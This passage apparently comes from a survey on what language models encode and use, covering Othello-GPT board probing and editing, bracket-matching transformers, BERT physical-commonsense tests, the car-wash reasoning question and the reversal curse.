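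Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, such as "C5", and never the board, the colours or the rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another model on games that did not open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

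They then trained probes to predict from a hidden state whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the figure of about 27 per cent for an untrained network. Small neural network probes got only 1.7 per cent wrong in the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on the untrained network, so the probe could not have computed the board by itself.

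### Editing one disc

To find out whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time:

1. They ran the model on an unfinished game and read the board from the hidden state at the latest move.
2. They chose a square, such as E6 with a white disc, and defined a target board that was the same except for a black disc on E6.
3. After layer 4, they adjusted the hidden state h in small steps until the probe reported the target board. Each step was h − α × gradient, where the gradient is the direction in which the probe's error grows fastest and α sets the step size.
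4. They let the next layer run. It partly restored the white disc, because it also drew on the hidden states of earlier moves, which still matched the original board. They therefore repeated the adjustment after every remaining layer, for five layers in all.
5. They compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the target board. Each illegal move on the list and each missing legal move counted as an error.

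Suppose the target board allows C4, D3 and F6, and the model's top three are C4, D3 and B5. That makes two errors, one for including B5 and one for leaving out F6.

Editing the hidden states reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 across 1,000 cases. In another 1,000 cases, the target boards could not arise in legal play, so the model could not have seen them in training. In those cases, editing reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

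This is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the predictions changed to the moves the new board allowed. It also reduces the concern about selectivity that applies to erasure in BERT, since other moves should have come out wrong if the edit had damaged the rest of the encoded board. Li and colleagues found that editing only the deepest layers worked less well, even though the probes' outputs matched the new board. They suggest that too few layers remained to work out the new moves, which fits a model that computes moves from the board.

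### "Mine" and "theirs"

The linear probes' failure depended on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent when the labels were black and white. Guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game would have scored 61.8 per cent.

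A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter. Let owner be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", let player be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let colour be 1 for black and −1 for white. Then

colour = owner × player

A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can't compute this product even if the hidden state encodes both factors perfectly. The probe therefore did poorly on black and white even though the hidden state contained the information.

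The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the current player's by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the hidden state at each layer. Average errors fell from 2.723 to 0.10. When they instead added the "empty" direction to erase a disc, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

### One board or many local rules?

Nanda and colleagues found the first complication themselves when they compared the earliest layer from which a probe could read the whole board with the earliest layer that gave all the legal moves. From about the 30th move, the legal moves were sometimes available at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. With few empty squares left, the model may predict legal moves from simpler cues, such as whether a square is empty and surrounded. But the board representation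 still mattered in the second half of the game, where editing it reduced errors from 1.988 to 0.112.

The model also seems to build and read the board through many small rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe a neuron that fires when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Its firing shifts the encoded state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The researchers searched for such rules automatically and found that short ones described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one later layer fairly well.

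They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a given square legal, such as a particular diagonal. The square's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 28.7 per cent of positions with that pattern, compared with 9.4 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but other parts of the model often make up for their loss. This is evidence against a single general procedure for applying the rules of Othello, but it is consistent with an encoded board, since many local rules can jointly produce one.

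A more serious challenge comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). If two openings lead to the same board, a model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both. Othello-GPT scored 0.98 out of 1 on a test of this. A second version, which Li and colleagues had trained on different games, roughly 110,000 from championships, scored 0.00. Yet probes could read about 90 per cent of squares correctly from that version too.

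The test is strict, because a model fails if it gives any sampled move more than 1 per cent probability after one opening and less after the other. A model that has learned to predict good moves might fail without losing track of the board. That explanation fits another result less well. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the model trained on random games still completed 97 per cent of games without an illegal move, while the model trained on championship games completed 5 per cent. The evidence for a coherent board thus applies to the model trained on random games, which is also the one that Nanda and colleagues edited.

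In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues took networks that already predicted Othello moves and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but still implied the right legal moves, which suggests that the networks had kept mainly the information needed to predict the next move. This doesn't contradict the results of the edits to Othello-GPT, because the clearest example came from Mamba, a different type of network, and fine-tuning changes the weights. Even a probe that is right on 99.6 per cent of squares would get at least one of the 64 wrong on nearly a quarter of boards, if its errors were independent.

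Researchers have not yet tested whether Othello-GPT uses some of the information it encodes. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes that could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify three kinds of rule violation. They left testing whether this information affects the model's predictions to future work.

### Depth, distance and the top of the stack

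*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses balanced brackets to test whether a transformer's predictions depend on the information that can be decoded from it. A string is balanced if every opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type and the most recently opened bracket always closes first. "([{}])" is balanced, but "([)]" is not.

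| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | [ | { | } | ] | ) |
| Depth: brackets still open | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Top of the stack: latest one still open | ( | [ | { | [ | ( | none |
| Distance from the first bracket | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Distance is the number of links between two brackets in a tree. For the last row, we assume a tree in which each matched pair is a node linked to its two brackets and to any pair directly inside it. So "(" is two links from its own ")", as in the study.

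A model needs only the top of the stack to choose the right closing bracket. After position 4, for example, "[" is the most recent bracket still open, so "]" is the only closing bracket allowed next.

The main models had two layers with one attention head each, and hidden states of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. Sharma and colleagues trained them on 10,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The models were between 98.2 and 100 per cent accurate on closing brackets at least ten positions after their openers. Accuracy was above 99.8 per cent on four harder versions of the task, with up to 40 types of bracket and a depth of up to 18.

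They trained linear probes to predict depth and distance from the final layer's hidden states, then tested the same approach on strings longer or deeper than those in the probes' training data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values in the 64-number model, followed by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Probe | Similar strings | Longer strings | Deeper strings |
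|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.67 (R² 0.44) | 0.18 (−2.20) | 0.38 (−1.00) |
| Distance | 0.35 (R² −0.17) | 0.18 (−1.98) | 0.19 (−1.18) |

The evidence that distance can be decoded is weak, since its probe did worse than guessing the average even on similar strings. Depth was easier to decode, particularly in the harder versions, where R² ranged from 0.71 to 0.89.

The top of the stack could be read from the model's attention without a trained probe. When the model had to produce a closing bracket, the attention head in the second layer put 98 to 99.7 per cent of its weight on the matching opener, compared with about 1.3 per cent if it had attended equally to every position. A linear probe on the hidden states also identified the top of the stack with 100 per cent accuracy, including on longer and deeper strings.

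### What happened after each removal

Sharma and colleagues removed depth and distance by projecting the probes' directions out of the hidden states, the same operation as a single round of erasure in BERT. Removing depth did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions. For distance, they removed between 2 and all 64 dimensions and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random directions.

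| Dimensions removed | Loss from distance directions | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |
| 64 | 93.1 | 95.9 |

The last row gives no information about distance, because both removals erase the whole state. In the other rows, removing the distance directions had less effect than removing random ones, probably because the random directions overlapped more with whatever encoded the bracket type.

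The researchers removed the link to the top of the stack by setting the attention score for the matching opener to minus infinity, which reduces its weight to zero. Accuracy in the harder versions fell by an average of 96.7 points (range 95.4 to 97.7). Blocking a random position instead lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

They used activation patching to find out when the model retrieves the bracket's type. They changed an opener to another type, so that the model predicted the wrong closer, and then pasted in hidden states from the original run at the position of the prediction. States from before the second layer's attention never restored the right answer, which shows that the model had not yet retrieved the type at that point. States from after it always did, but this was guaranteed, as the researchers note, because the rest of the computation at that position depends only on the pasted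 state.

### Whether depth and distance are really unused

These results show that the directions found by the depth and distance probes matter little to the choice of closing bracket once attention has found the opener, but they may help attention find it. Attention compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe directions from queries and keys, the attention weight on the matching opener fell by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89 for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. They conclude that these directions help determine which positions the model attends to. But they report no comparison with random directions for this test, and removing random directions from the hidden states had done great damage.

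The accuracy score also covers only distant closing brackets. A string at its maximum depth must close a bracket next, so a model could use depth to predict whether a bracket closes next, and this score would not detect that use.

The results for the top of the stack give another reason for caution. Removing its probe direction from the hidden states did much less harm than blocking attention, and Sharma and colleagues infer that the model uses this information in the attention pattern rather than in the hidden states. However, the output step uses only the final hidden state, so the bracket's type has to pass through it. More likely, the removal was incomplete. The removal of depth may also have been incomplete, but the model still scored perfectly afterward, which makes it less likely that depth is important for choosing distant closing brackets.

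### How far the results carry over to large language models

Sharma and colleagues repeated their tests on simple English sentences built from a template, in which the verb had to agree with a subject separated from it by up to three other nouns. Four small models scored 99.2 to 99.4 per cent. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced three of them to chance accuracy. The fourth moved some of the information in the first layer, and failed only when the researchers blocked attention in both layers. One of the extra bracket models also used the first layer instead of the second. Models with the same design can therefore use different mechanisms even on a tiny task, so a result about one large model may not hold for another.

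Size alone does not seem to prevent a model from learning the Othello board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the layout of the board. But these models still learned from Othello moves, where one board determines every legal continuation, and ordinary text has no equivalent of that board.

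Results from language models themselves are less clear-cut. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues asked models about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it judged further statements the same way for both sets in only 21 per cent of cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the test counted a single inconsistent judgement as a failure, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems. The result still shows that correct answers are poor evidence of a coherent internal state, as results from the championship version of Othello-GPT had also suggested.

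Probing is also harder to interpret in language models because the text alone may be enough to predict the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined four well-known claims that models represent geography, the Othello board, truth and user demographics. Garg compared each probe's score with what simple features of the input could predict, and found that some of the claims held up while the text itself largely explained others.

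The small models show that training on next-move prediction can produce an internal board that the model uses, and that a decodable property can have little effect on the answers researchers measure. They don't show how often either happens in large language models, though the two Othello-GPTs suggest that the training data affects this. Human writing is probably more like the championship games than the random ones, because people choose their words for a purpose and never write most of the sentences they could.

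## Physical common sense: properties BERT could guess but not connect

People seldom write down what every reader takes for granted, so it may never appear in a model's training text. In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) ask who would ever write that their house must be bigger than they are because they can walk inside it. Rogers and colleagues rely mainly on this study for their claim that BERT cannot reason from its knowledge of the world.

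### Objects, properties and affordances

Forbes and colleagues distinguish an object's properties, which describe what it is like, from its affordances, which are what people do with it. For example, needing fuel is a property of a boat, and being driven is an affordance. One often implies the other, since something people drive probably needs fuel.

The researchers set three yes-or-no tasks:

- **Object and property:** is an accordion squishy?
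- **Object and affordance:** do people drive boats?
- **Affordance and property:** does a thing that people plug in need electricity?

The researchers collected judgements on 1,024 objects in 220 photographs. Annotators marked which of 50 properties each object had and chose from 504 verbs for what they might do with it. The three most common verbs counted as the object's affordances, and three random verbs served as wrong answers. For the first task, annotators also judged 514 objects by name alone.

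There was no existing list of which affordances imply which properties, so the researchers linked the two through objects. If annotators chose "lace up" for a pair of boots, the boots' properties counted as the correct ones for "lace up". The model received the verb and the property but not the object.

The researchers turned each pair into a sentence, such as "An accordion is squishy", and fine-tuned the larger BERT to judge whether the pair matched. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true matches the model finds):

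F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are 10 true matches and a model labels eight pairs as matches, six of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.6 and its F1 0.67. Micro F1 pools all decisions, while macro F1 averages separate scores for each object, affordance or property, so rare ones count as much as common ones. The table gives results for the photographed objects, with one macro F1 score averaged over the first item in each pair, followed by another averaged over the second.

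| Task | Macro F1, BERT | Macro F1, human | Micro F1, BERT | Micro F1, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and property | 0.64, 0.59 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Object and affordance | 0.87, 0.77 | 0.83, 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Affordance and property | 0.36, 0.25 | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

On the third task, BERT's average score across properties was no better than the 0.26 from coin flips. Forbes and colleagues concluded that models learn the associations people write down, such as which verbs go with "boat", but not the inferences people leave unsaid.

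### What the low scores support

The size of the gap depends on the measure. By micro F1, BERT nearly matched the human on the third task and scored higher on the other two. The human scores come from one expert who answered 50 samples per task. If each sample was a single pair, most of the 50 properties came up once or not at all, so the human macro scores are based on too few decisions per property to compare well with BERT's.

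The third task also had a low ceiling. Even the human expert had a micro F1 of only 0.40, probably because the object was hidden. People pick up both bananas and frisbees, but only bananas are edible, so "pick up" and "edible" could be a match in one example and a mismatch in another.

Fine-tuning further limits the conclusion, because the study measured how well BERT learned to match pairs from examples, not whether the pre-trained model connects facts it has already stored. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only a classifier on top. Fine-tuning the whole model raised the scores, but they reached the same conclusion. They did not check in either version whether BERT had the relevant facts about the particular objects it got wrong.

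Forbes and colleagues did not test whether BERT can infer that houses are bigger than people, which the survey gives as an example of something BERT cannot infer. They mentioned houses only to illustrate what people leave unsaid. Their 50 properties include "is big", but none compares two things, and their affordance data contain no houses.

### Comparing sizes without fine-tuning

Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, came much closer to testing the house example. They gave pre-trained models, without further training, cloze prompts such as "The size of a nail is usually much ___ than the size of a house" and compared the probabilities of "larger" and "smaller". As Lialin and colleagues point out, success on such a test must come from pre-training, but failure may only mean that the wording was unfamiliar.

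Three versions of BERT scored between 52 and 56 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The large version of RoBERTa scored 84 per cent. It predicted that a house is larger than a nail, a pen, a laptop and a table, and smaller than a city. But it also predicted that a house is larger than the sun, that a house is larger than an airplane, and that an airplane is larger than a house. The model contained a good deal of information about size, but its answers did not form a consistent order.

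This result counts against Forbes and colleagues' prediction that models would gain physical reasoning only from new designs, not from more data. RoBERTa differs from BERT mainly in its training, which used far more text. But more data alone was not enough, since the smaller RoBERTa scored only 50 per cent.

RoBERTa's comparisons also depended on familiar numbers. The large version was right 98 per cent of the time when it compared two people's ages, and 76 per cent when the prompt gave their birth years. When the researchers replaced the birth years with typical ages, accuracy fell to 12 per cent. The model seemed to treat the numbers as ages despite the word "born".

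### More steps, lower accuracy

Rogers and colleagues cited two other studies for their claim about reasoning. In *What Does My QA Model Know?*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2019) built multiple-choice questions from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts by type. Trousers are a garment, and a garment is a kind of clothing, so getting from "trousers" to "clothing" takes two steps. Richardson and Sabharwal tested a RoBERTa model already trained on school science questions.

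Accuracy fell most when the model had to pick a more specific type of a given concept from five closely related options. It dropped from 47 per cent when the answer was one level below the concept to 15 per cent when it was four levels below, which is worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The model may have failed to chain four facts together, but concepts four levels down are also likely to be more obscure, so it may not have known the word.

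Accuracy on easier two-step questions of this kind, with random wrong options, rose from 59 to 77 per cent after training on only 100 examples. Richardson and Sabharwal took such quick improvement as evidence that the model already had much of the knowledge. After training on up to 3,000 examples, the model scored 89.4 per cent on all questions about specific types, compared with 95.5 per cent for people, though its accuracy still fell as the number of steps grew. The human figure is inflated because the researchers had removed questions that the annotators got wrong.

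The other study, *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), tested whether models, without fine-tuning, gave sensible sentences higher scores than less sensible ones. The researchers calculated each sentence's score by hiding each word in turn and averaging the log probabilities the model gave to the hidden words. The larger BERT picked the right conjunction in 93.4 per cent of cases, compared with 99.3 per cent for people. It resolved only 61.8 per cent of difficult pronouns, compared with 92.0 per cent for people. One such pronoun is "it" when a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too large.

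Two annotators counted the inference steps in 100 examples from each of seven datasets. Accuracy tended to be lower on datasets with more steps, but two of the seven did not fit the pattern. The datasets also differ in subject, length and format, any of which could affect accuracy, so the comparison is weak evidence that the extra steps caused the errors.

In a smaller but more informative experiment in the same study, the researchers changed a word or two so that the better sentence became the worse one. "People usually like wealth" makes more sense than "People hardly like wealth", but replacing "like" with "hate" in both reverses this. They called a model consistent if it got both versions right or both wrong. Guessing would make a model consistent 50 per cent of the time. The larger BERT was consistent in only 26 or 27 per cent of cases when they added, deleted or replaced words, and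 in 54 per cent when they swapped two words. BERT therefore mostly kept its original choice after the first three kinds of change, when it should have reversed it, much as it did when Ettinger added "not".

### Teaching a model to use what it has stored

*Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) showed that RoBERTa-large can learn to combine a fact it has stored with one given in the text. The model had to judge statements such as "A whale has a belly button". The text included the rule that mammals have belly buttons, among irrelevant statements, but did not say that whales are mammals.

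The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 31,000 examples and tested it on different concepts. It was right 65.2 per cent of the time without the rule, 88.8 per cent with it, and 99.7 per cent when the text also said that whales are mammals.

They also checked whether the model had the missing facts by testing whether, on its own, it accepted "A whale is a mammal" and rejected "A whale is a fish". When it judged both statements correctly, its final answers were right 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with only 13.0 per cent when it got both wrong. Adding the correct facts to the text when the model had them wrong raised overall accuracy from 88.8 to 98.3 per cent. The pattern was similar for invented properties such as "group-1", which the model could not have read about. Although the researchers didn't intervene on hidden states, these results are good evidence that the model used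 its stored information, because its final answers followed that information even when it was false.

The researchers left statements such as "A whale is a mammal" out of half the training examples, so that the model would need the facts it had stored. When they kept these statements in every example, the model answered "false" whenever one was missing. The pre-trained network was the same in both cases and had presumably stored the same facts, so whether the model used them depended on the fine-tuning.

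Models did not always need explicit practice at combining facts. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on trivia questions, which it had to answer from memory, and on logic puzzles, which included all the facts it needed. They then gave it a text with a rule about size and asked which animals a person would like to buy. The model had to supply the animals' sizes itself and was right 91.6 per cent of the time, though the test covered only 24 pairs of animals.

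In all these tests the text supplied part of the reasoning, which is easier than combining two stored facts when the prompt contains neither.

Pre-training alone does not seem to teach the whale type of inference. In *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021) trained a BERT model from scratch. At 20 points during training, they inserted statements such as "birds can fly" into the training text and checked, after one update, whether the model had become more confident that robins can fly. By the end of pre-training, the insertions raised the probability of the correct word no more than that of a control word. When they fine-tuned the same model on the whale-type questions, it scored 89 per cent.

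These results are compatible. Porada and colleagues tested whether learning one fact changes what a model has stored about another, while the fine-tuned models combined facts when answering. A model could combine facts when answering even if learning one doesn't change what it has stored about another.

### Should you walk to the car wash?

A question that spread online in early 2026 exposed a similar failure in much newer models. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a Mastodon post by someone who had asked ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. All four said to walk, which would leave the car at home.

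For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) wrote 100 questions of this sort in 20 categories and tested eight models several times on each question. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 39.7 per cent. The average was 40 per cent in the category that includes the car-wash problem. Extended thinking, in which a model writes out reasoning before it answers, raised the overall scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by only about three points.

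Tang argues that the models know a car must be at the car wash but fail to "activate" that knowledge. This is plausible, but Tang did not test separately whether they had it. The scores are also weak evidence about physical common sense in general, because Tang based the categories on known failures and each has only five questions. Tang did not formally compare the models with humans. The car wash question is odd, like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a charitable reader might assume that the car is already there.

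*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* attributes the error to "salience bias", meaning that the stated distance outweighs the unstated need to bring the car. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested this kind of explanation by making seven models answer immediately and comparing the probabilities of "walk" and "drive". Six models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings of the question, on average between about nine and a million times that of "drive". The seventh, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, always gave "drive" the higher probability.

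When the researchers hid or contradicted the distance, every model's answer shifted towards "drive". Changing the goal of washing the car had smaller effects, which did not always go in the same direction.

They also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that took the need for the car into account should prefer "drive" to the car wash at any distance. But asking about the car wash instead of the coffee shop reduced the preference for walking by a roughly constant amount at every distance, usually too little to change the answer over short distances. The models may have given some weight to the need for the car, much as "not" shifted Llama's answers in the right direction without always correcting them. The word "car" could also make "drive" more likely by association, and the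 comparison with a coffee shop cannot separate the two explanations.

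## Facts learned in one direction: the reversal curse

The car-wash question doesn't show whether the models had the missing fact, partly because outsiders don't know exactly what those models were trained on. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts, training a model on them and then testing it on them. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Reversal Curse* and found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot name A when asked about B.

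"Is" stands for any relation here. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reverse question must be a valid inverse. If Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, then Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, but "a robin is a bird" does not imply that a bird is a robin.

### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up people such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 people whose names came before their descriptions, 30 whose descriptions came first, and 30 who appeared in both orders in separate documents. The last 30 gave the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings per order, and the test questions used new wordings.

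| Order in training | Correct when asked in that order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model might learn something about the reverse direction and still not give the right name. The researchers therefore checked 12 training runs, across four sizes of GPT-3, to see whether the correct name had become more probable than a random one. They found no significant difference in any run, and in 11 of the 12 the correct name was slightly less probable on average. With only 30 names per run, they could have missed a small effect. Still, this result differs from the errors on negation, where "not" usually moved Llama's scores in the right direction even when the answer stayed wrong.

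The models could reverse a fact when the prompt contained it. With three worked examples also in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 100 per cent in seven of eight tests and 96.7 per cent in the other.

To test facts about real people, the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked it to name a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity in only 33 per cent of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. Its training to protect privacy may also have made it avoid some answers, but Llama-1 models without such training were also worse at naming the child than the parent.

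### What a next-word update changes

Training a model on "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" adjusts its weights to make the title more probable after the name. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this changes how the model represents Hawthorne, so that the name leads to the title. Changing the representation of the title as well would be useful, but the update is "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicts the title from the name, and not on whether it will ever have to predict the name from the title.

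The simplest possible model makes this exact. Suppose it is a table of weights W, with a row for each item it reads and a column for each item it might predict:

P(B after A) = exp(W[A,B]) / sum of exp(W[A,x]) over all items x

Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B given A. The formula for this probability contains only row A of W, so the update raises W[A,B] and lowers the rest of that row. The reverse question depends on W[B,A], which is in row B and doesn't change however often the model is trained on the sentence.

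Unlike the entries in this table, a transformer's facts share weights, so learning one direction could in principle help with the other. Wang and Sun (2025) showed in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that it sometimes does. They represented each person or thing with a single vector instead of a name made of tokens, then trained ordinary transformers on facts in both directions for some entities and in one direction for others. On the missing directions, the models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that averages 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. These scores are slightly inflated because Wang and Sun used the test questions to pick the best version of each model.

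Wang and Sun propose that the reversal curse arises from how the model represents names. In their account, it forms one representation of Hawthorne in the lower layers when it reads his name and another in the upper layers when it is about to predict it, and nothing links the two. They also argue that people with similar names activate some of the same neurons, so an update about one person disturbs what the model has learned about another.

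### A hundred thousand biographies

Berglund's models had been trained on a great deal of other text before the invented facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, part 3.1, controlled all the training data by training small models from scratch, mostly in the style of GPT-2. They generated six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and city of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half.

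With one biography per person, a model predicted the start of each detail in the training text with more than 99 per cent accuracy, but it correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the second half. A model more than five times as large did no better after 1,350 passes through the text. The main exception was the birth date, which always came straight after the name and was answered correctly 33 per cent of the time.

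Rewriting the training text made most of the difference:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on the last layer's hidden states as the model read a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe could hardly ever identify the employer until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped from about 2 to nearly 100 per cent. The person's name was therefore not enough to recall the employer, and the model seemed to rely on the earlier details together, so that a certain birth date, city and university led to Meta. When the model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled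 biographies per person, probes could recover all six details almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. Shuffling changes which details come before the employer, so the name is the only reliable cue.

In another test, the model read only the person's name. The accuracy of probes in recovering the details from it closely matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy in answering questions. Decodability and use were therefore closely related here, unlike for phrase boundaries in BERT. This is not very surprising, since the probe and the question both require the model to get from a name to a detail.

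A model can also learn this way of storing facts from text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although the text about them had not changed. They also tried mixing questions about half the people into the training from the start. The model then answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half correctly, with one biography per person.

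### Classifying, comparing and searching backwards

In part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li started with models that could give almost everyone's birth date and 98 per cent of their subjects. They fine-tuned these models to do simple tasks with the facts, such as saying whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. For other tasks, they gave each of the 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. The table shows accuracy on new people after training on 50,000 others, first when the model had to answer immediately and then when it wrote down the month or subject first.

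| Task | Guessing | Immediate answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Who was born later in the year? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Which of five groups is the subject in? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Who has the luckier subject? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is it? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Models could learn to classify months without first writing them down, but they needed 10,000 examples to reach 76 per cent accuracy, although there are only 12 months to sort. In a larger version of the experiment, models compared subjects barely better than chance even after 2.5 million examples. Training on examples with the facts written out hardly helped when the model then had to answer immediately. These failures differ from those after single biographies, because here the model did give the month or subject when asked for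 it. It could not retrieve the fact and use it in a single step, a difficulty that also arises in chaining two facts.

Accuracy at searching backwards was close to zero, even when the question listed all six details and asked only for a first name. Some of the training text repeated the full name at the start of every sentence, so many details came before a mention of the name. That didn't help, probably because the model could copy the name from the opening sentence without having to work it out from the details. Accuracy improved only when the training text gave details before the first mention of the name, in which case the search was no longer backwards.

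Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar gap in GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could generate the next sentence 65.9 per cent of the time but the previous one only 0.8 per cent of the time. It did better with the Bible, where it could write down the verse's number, subtract one and generate the verse with that number.

### Changing the training

One remedy is to show the model each fact in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used each training text twice, once as written and once reversed, with the words within each name kept in order. "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" would also appear as "Abyssal Melodies composed Uriah Hawthorne". For the same amount of computation, this worked far better on reversal tasks than standard training. They argue that more ordinary text would not solve the problem,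 because most facts appear rarely, even across the whole internet.

A language model can also write the missing versions. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) repeated the celebrity experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got almost no reversals right, but with the entire training set in the prompt it got nearly all of them right. Fine-tuning worked about as well as the prompt when the training set also included rephrasings and reversals written by a model.

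They also found two reasons not to overstate the curse. First, the fine-tuned model always favored names that had been answers during training, regardless of the description. Its near-zero accuracy therefore partly reflects a strong bias toward those names, which could hide a weak link to the right one. Second, when the facts belonged to a larger system of categories, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may reverse it to "eagles are a type of bird" partly because it was also trained on the fact that eagles have wings.

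Other remedies change the training task. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained BERT on the invented celebrities by hiding words, and it answered 86.4 per cent of the reverse questions correctly. Gemma 3, which reads from left to right, reached 45.0 per cent with a similar method. When the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, both scores fell to zero. The training had to make the model predict A from B, even if the model could read in both directions.

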